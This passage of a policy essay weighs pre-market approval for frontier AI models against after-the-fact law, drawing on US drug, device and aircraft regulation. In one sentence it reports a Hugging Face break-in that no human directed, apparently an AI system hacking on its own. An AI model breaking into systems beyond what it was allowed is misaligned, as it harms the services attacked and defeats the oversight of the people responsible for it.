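But practice accumulates knowledge only about problems that people have actually faced. Suppose somebody thinks it equally likely that approval of software would work well or badly. Governments would almost certainly have left spreadsheets alone in either case, since spreadsheets were rarely dangerous. If the chance of that was 95% where approval works badly and 90% where it works well, then learning that governments did leave them alone raises the probability that approval works badly from 50% to only about 51%:

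0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 0.51

The numbers are invented, but any two numbers that close together give a similar result. When nobody had much reason to do something, a long record of not doing it is weak evidence against doing it.

Opponents of licensing can learn more from governments' attempts at something similar than from the claim that nothing like it was ever tried. The NSA took years to evaluate Windows, computers soon exceeded the export thresholds, and the FCC eventually let manufacturers declare their own machines compliant. These episodes are evidence that approval would be slow and that its thresholds would become outdated, but they are weaker evidence about whether approval could prevent a catastrophe.

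General law is weak here because it mostly acts after the harm. The threat of a lawsuit can make a developer more careful if the developer can pay for the damage and the victims can prove who caused it. But a company can't pay for a pandemic, and the victims of a cyberattack may never find out which model the criminals used. Criminal law is also a poor fit for an accident like the Hugging Face break-in, because American hacking offences generally require a person who meant to break in, and OpenAI says no human directed the attack. Mandatory insurance could solve part of the problem without an approval requirement, but only up to the amount insurers would cover.

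### How drug and device approval began

Until 1938, the United States relied mainly on general law and after-the-fact enforcement for most medicines. In 1937, the S.E. Massengill Company, a Tennessee drug maker, started selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. Its chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell but did not test its safety, and no law required it to.

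More than 100 people died, many of them children. The FDA sent inspectors across the country and recovered most of the 240 gallons that Massengill had made. It could seize the drug only because the label said "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, and it didn't. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no legal grounds to seize it. Nobody had the authority to check the drug before it was sold, though families could sue afterwards.

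Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of June 1938. A company now had to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, and could start selling it after 60 days unless the agency objected. The rule had some precedent. A 1902 law, passed after a contaminated antitoxin killed 13 children in St. Louis, already required makers of vaccines and antitoxins to have federal licences.

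In 1960 and 1961 the FDA's power to refuse a drug allowed Frances Kelsey, one of its reviewers, to keep thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly asking for better evidence. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere. In 1962 Congress began to require both proof that a drug worked and the agency's explicit approval.

Medical devices took much longer to come under pre-market approval. The 1938 Act let the FDA act against dangerous devices only once they were on sale. In the late 1960s the agency persuaded courts to treat a few products, such as a surgical thread, as drugs so that it could review them before they were sold. An agency that stretched a definition that far today might well lose in court under the major questions doctrine.

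In 1970 a government committee linked devices to about 10,000 injuries and 731 deaths over roughly a decade, many of them involving heart valves. A contraceptive called the Dalkon Shield went on sale in the United States in 1971. More than two million American women used it before the manufacturer withdrew it in 1974, and doctors linked it to serious infections, infertility and several deaths. In 1976 Congress created the three device classes and required premarket review for the riskier products.

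Aviation companies, by contrast, asked for federal approval without waiting for one famous crash, though flying was dangerous at the time. They wanted federal rules to win the public's trust, and Congress introduced aircraft certification with their support in 1926. Mark and Scher cite the FAA as an example of government waiting for a catastrophe, since Congress created it after a midair collision over the Grand Canyon in 1956, but federal certification was already about 30 years old by then.

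### Whether to wait for a disaster

None of these approval systems could have started if the lack of a precedent had been decisive. The lack of a precedent is therefore not enough to rule out pre-market approval for frontier models, but this does not show that they are suited to it.

Drugs and devices had features that made approval workable. A bottle of medicine had a label, a dose and an intended patient, so an official in 1938 could ask whether it would poison somebody who took it as directed. Officials could also count the bottles and collect them. A model has no single use to test, and nobody can count the copies people have downloaded.

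Drug regulators in 1938 lacked much of the knowledge their successors have, so the contrast with frontier models is weaker than it looks. Large randomised trials became standard only later, partly because the FDA demanded better evidence. But the regulators of 1938 did know what they were trying to find out. Downloaded models can't be recalled, which makes an approval rule easier to evade but also makes waiting more dangerous, since inspectors could not collect the copies after something went wrong.

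Waiting to regulate until harms appear lets officials write rules for the harms that occur, and the public gets useful products sooner. Requiring approval causes harms that are easy to overlook because the people affected never learn what they missed. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the 1962 drug law had cut the number of new medicines by more than half. Other economists have disputed how much of the decline the law caused, but a regulator who blames every accident on lax rules and ignores delayed cures will be too strict.

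But a government that waits to learn from the first disaster is also choosing to accept the harm it causes. The 1937 disaster killed about 100 people. One in which a model helped someone start an epidemic or shut down a power grid might kill far more.

Governments can reduce this problem without requiring approval immediately. Congress was able to pass the 1938 Act about eight months after the sulfanilamide deaths partly because it had been debating drafts since 1933. The AI bills of 2026 could help in the same way even if they stall, provided that their drafters settle the hard questions about standards, appeals and staff in advance.
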